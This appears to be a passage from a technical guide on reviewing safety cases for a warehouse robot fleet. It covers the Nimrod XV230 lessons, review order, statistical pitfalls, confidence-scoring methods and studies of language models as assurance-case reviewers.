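The people who run the warehouse need to know which parts of the safety case depend on them. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) proposes marking these parts of the design argument with "operational claim points". Each point links to a separate argument about daily operation. In the paper's insulin pump example, the design argument assumes routine use, and the operational argument covers hospital procedures, training and check-ups for patients who use the pump at home.

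The warehouse developer could add such a mark to the definition of the operating domain. The shift supervisor would then get a short argument about keeping the aisles as planned, accompanying visitors and reporting blocked sensors, without the material on confidence bounds. Before moving a row of shelves, the supervisor could use the same argument to check whom to ask and which claims the move would reopen.

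## Reviewing a generated report

Nobody may restore a claim without the independent reviewer, so the fleet's safety depends partly on how well that person reviews the report. In a safety case written by hand, broken references and contradictory numbers often reveal careless work. A generated report lacks these warning signs because it looks equally tidy whether its argument is good or bad. The reviewer must therefore look for many of the errors outside the report.

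### What the Nimrod's reviewers signed

The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and still missed the hazard that destroyed XV230. Haddon-Cave published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. He criticises three organisations:

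- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately didn't disclose this when it handed over the work. The fatal hazard, a hot-air duct close to fuel, was both open and unclassified.
- The Ministry of Defence's project team didn't read the manufacturer's reports carefully, signed off the work and later rated the fatal hazard "tolerable".
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

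Careful reading would have revealed the open hazards, but other errors were invisible on paper. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* compares the safety case with the real aircraft:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fire protected the zone | The zone had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only during engine start | The duct was routinely in use throughout flight |
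| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

A program could have flagged the hazards marked "open", but not the error about the fire suppression system, because a false sentence with a valid document number looks just like a true one. A mechanic who knew that part of the aircraft would probably have spotted the error at once, but the authors wrote the safety case without enough help from the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod.

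There is at least an even chance that no part of the aircraft failed. The fuel most likely came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, through a valve that worked as designed. A reviewer looking only for broken components would have missed this hazard. Similarly, checking only for violations of R1 would miss a robot that follows R1 and still hits someone.

Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted the ministry to keep them but rename them "risk cases", write them in-house, shorten them and give front-line operators and maintainers a major role.

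### An order of reading

The usual manual review, devised by Tim Kelly, has four stages: understand the argument, check its notation, check that the author has expressed it fully enough, and then criticise it. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, report that in large safety cases, reviewers may have to dig so hard for the argument that they end up commenting mainly on presentation. A generator lays out the argument and can check the notation, so the reviewer can start criticising much sooner. For the warehouse report, a sensible order would be:

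1. Check the scope and version on site. Read the version numbers off several robots, and walk the aisles with the plan in hand.
2. Look for missing hazards. Write a separate list, with help from people who work near the robots, before reading the developer's.
3. Test the assumptions, starting with those that support the most claims. If G8 assumes a fixed aisle layout, ask the shift supervisor when the shelves last moved.
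4. Read the counter-evidence before the supporting evidence, then look for more in places the generator doesn't read, such as the first-aid book and repair records.
5. Recalculate the claims that rest on the log. With 3 violations in 119,403 decided encounters, the upper bound should come out at about 0.0065%.
6. Trace a sample of raw records from the claim to the sensor data, and another sample from the sensor data back to the claim.

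The site visit comes first because reviewers can easily skip it. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who complained that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

A reviewer who writes a separate hazard list can also use it to roughly estimate how many hazards both lists miss. Suppose the developer lists 20 hazards and the reviewer lists 12, with 10 on both lists. The developer found 10 of the reviewer's 12, or 83%. If the developer found the same share of all hazards, there would be 24. The two lists together contain 22, so about two hazards are on neither. This estimate is probably too low, because both people will have thought of the obvious hazards first.

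For the forward trace, the reviewer starts from the count behind G1, picks a record, recomputes the verdict from its readings and compares those readings with the raw sensor file. The sample should include all three violations, some satisfied verdicts with very small margins and some records chosen at random. The backward trace can reveal missing records, which the forward trace cannot. For this trace, the reviewer picks random moments in the sensor data or camera footage and checks whether the encounters at those moments appear in the log.

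This kind of sample can expose a fault that affects many records, such as a clock error, but it can't establish that nearly every verdict is right. If 60 randomly chosen satisfied verdicts all prove correct, then by the rule of three, up to 5% of all satisfied verdicts could still be wrong, or about 6,000 in the whole log. Replay can check every verdict against the stored readings, so the reviewer should ask for a replay as well as a sample.

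### How common failures show

| Failure | How it shows | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody chose the denominator afterwards | The period starts just after a bad week, or the unit has changed from encounters to hours | The counting rules lodged before the log began, and the result with neighbouring weeks included |
| Somebody discarded the inconclusive verdicts | The total equals satisfied plus violated, and the record numbers have gaps | The full list of record numbers; a warehouse total of 119,403 would be 597 short |
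| One log serves as several independent sources | Several items of evidence cover the same dates and operating hours | The raw data behind each item |
| The evidence is stale | A test names an older version, or took place before the last change to the building | The date and version of every item against the record of changes |
| A fluent argument lacks a step | The text moves from correct numbers to a conclusion with "therefore" | Whether every lower claim could be true and the upper claim false |

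Repeated use of one log can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a report supports G1 with the verifier log, a dashboard of weekly violation rates and a monthly safety summary. If these were independent and each had a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance of all three being misleading would be 1 in 1,000. But the dashboard and the summary take their numbers from the log, so all three are misleading whenever the log is, and the chance of that is 1 in 10.

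A missing step is harder to spot because every statement in the text may be true. A language model could write this about the warehouse: "The verifier recorded only three violations in 120,000 encounters. An independent camera audit found that the log contains 99.5% of encounters. The fleet therefore meets its limit with a wide margin." The first two sentences are accurate, but the argument omits what the robots did in the missing 0.5% of encounters, a share fifty times the permitted violation rate.

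### Does arguing for safety bias the argument?

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to argue that the fleet is safe will look for tests it passed and tend to explain away failures as exceptions. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among several criticisms, along with a lack of guidance on building effective arguments and difficulty in capturing uncertainty.

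A related criticism is that writing the report can displace safety work. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. A generator cuts the hours spent on writing, but the company decides whether those hours go into safety work.

Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. According to *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, this claim drew particular attention in the American debate after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The claim is weak evidence against safety cases, because governments tend to require them in industries that are already dangerous. It would be fairer to compare similar installations with and without safety cases.

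The objection about bias is stronger. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against some criticisms, including the mistaken idea that developers write them only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. The usual reply is that reviewers should look for defeaters, as in Assurance 2.0, and try to show that the system is unsafe.

Listing defeaters helps only if the search for them is thorough. A developer in a hurry may list the ones that are easiest to answer. If a report contains forty defeaters and none of them led to a change in the robots or the argument, the reviewer should suspect that the search was superficial. Someone who gains nothing from the fleet's approval should do at least part of the search.

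There is little experimental evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues found very little research that evaluated the method as a whole and no programme to test its claimed benefits one by one. They point out that the same question remains unanswered for most other safety activities, so the gap doesn't count against safety cases in particular. But it means the warehouse manager shouldn't treat the existence of a safety case as evidence that the fleet is safe.

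### Numbers for confidence

A reviewer with a hundred pages to judge may want a single confidence score. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested twelve methods for producing one. Where possible, they reproduced the worked example from the method's original paper, changed it slightly and checked whether the result was still plausible. They found counterexamples for nine methods. Two of the other three had no worked example they could replicate, and the example for the third was unsuitable. Bloomfield and Rushby cite this review.

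One common problem was that a score could hide missing evidence or evidence against a claim. Suppose a method averages the confidence in twenty claims. If nineteen score 0.95 and one has failed and scores 0, the average is still 0.90. In the warehouse, the failed claim could be G6, without which the argument for G1 fails.

Scores could also depend on how the author divides up the hazards. If one well-controlled hazard scores 1 and one uncontrolled hazard scores 0, the average is 0.5. If the author splits the first into nine smaller hazards, each scoring 1, the average rises to 0.9, although the robots are no safer.

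Only one of the twelve methods came with an experiment. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge steps in an argument on a five-point scale, and later to judge some of them again. The students' two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of step. The method's results differed from the students' answers by about as much. This is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski used the same data to set up and test the method, and agreement with the students doesn't show that the students were right.

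Supporters of another method surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Graydon and Holloway note that people in such surveys may give the answer they think the researchers want.

The effort required is another obstacle. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated it for three methods. The first uses a Bayesian belief network, which links the claims by probabilities. The second uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which keeps disbelief separate from lack of knowledge. The third, Certus, uses verbal levels of belief and rules for combining them. For an argument with about 350 nodes, close to the average of six published cases, they estimated:

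| Method | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case | Decisions, worst case | Hours, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 10,141 | 270 |
| Bayesian belief network | 480 | 14 | 971 | 18 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 26 | 1,716 | 34 |

In the average case, tools supply default settings for four out of five steps. Diemert and Weber chose the times by intuition, without timing any users. They allowed five minutes for each judgement about evidence and half a minute for each decision about how claims combine. Certus is their own method, and Diemert works for a company that sells assurance case software.

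The evidence judgements take up about 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. Dempster–Shafer looks slow mainly because it requires two judgements on each item, and the model allows five minutes for each. Five minutes is enough to enter a number but not to find out whether the camera audit was sound. For the warehouse, the time would probably be better spent tracing records, with the open defeaters listed individually instead of combined into a score.

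### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, then used the rules to prompt four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and classified their strengths and problems by topic. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems but also invented facts and made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary.

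Current models would probably do better, as with the studies of generated safety cases. But a review could score well on all three measures and still miss the only serious fault. A company should therefore test a model reviewer with planted faults, as it does the generator, and also count its false alarms. The same test would be useful for human reviewers.

Language models can also write defeaters, but people may disagree about which ones are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) used 171 defeaters that a language model had written for an earlier study. The defeaters concerned a car's adaptive cruise control and the machine protection system at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One was that the argument relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss.

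Two safety experts had rated three parts of each defeater: what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. The scale was 0 for absent or non-compliant, 1 for generic, and 2 for specific and reasonable. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Large Hadron Collider |
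|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where it is | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

For the lowest value, the experts gave the same rating to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced 57% agreement, given how often each expert used each rating. A single reviewer's opinion is therefore a poor reason to delete a defeater.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the ratings, using defeaters on which both experts agreed. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false ones. The program predicts whether the experts would judge a defeater specific and reasonable, which doesn't establish that the defeater is true of the machine. It also uses how similar the defeater's wording is to the safety case's. This could count against the most valuable suggestions, such as one about kneeling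 workers in a report that never mentions posture.

The warehouse reviewer should finish the separate list before asking a model for any further hazards and defeaters. The reviewer should give very little weight to a model's review that finds no problems, and even less if the same model drafted the report, because it may overlook the same gap twice.

### An acceptance checklist for the warehouse

The reviewer decides separately whether the report is accurate and whether it supports the claim. The warehouse reviewer signed the page for G1 as accurate even though its claim was "not supported". Here too, one failed check is enough to reject a claim that depends on it.

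The table assumes that the version numbers matched during the site visit and that the hazard lists were those in the example above.

| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the robots match the versions in the report? | Yes, on every robot the reviewer inspected | Pass |
| Did the developer fix the counting rules before the log began? | The rules match the copy lodged before 5 April | Pass |
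| Do the verdicts add up, including the inconclusive ones? | 119,400 + 3 + 597 = 120,000 | Pass |
| Does the report show the evidence against G1? | It lists the 3 violations and the 10 encounters missing from the log | Pass |
| Is the list of hazards complete? | The reviewer found 2 hazards that the developer hadn't listed | Open |
| Is R1 adequate? | The developer still has to set a lower top speed and a limit on braking delay, and test both | Open |
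| Has anyone tested this version of the verifier? | There is no test with staged violations on file for version 1.0 | Open |
| Has anyone settled the inconclusive verdicts? | Nobody has reviewed the footage of the 597 encounters | Open |
| Does evidence from outside the log show that it is complete enough? | The camera audit found 10 of 2,000 encounters missing | Fail |
| Does the log apply to future encounters? | There are no tests in other conditions on file | Open |
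| Do the lower claims together establish G1? | The reviewer accepted this step for pattern 1.2 | Pass |
| Does the evidence support G1? | No, because the log is incomplete | Reject the claim |
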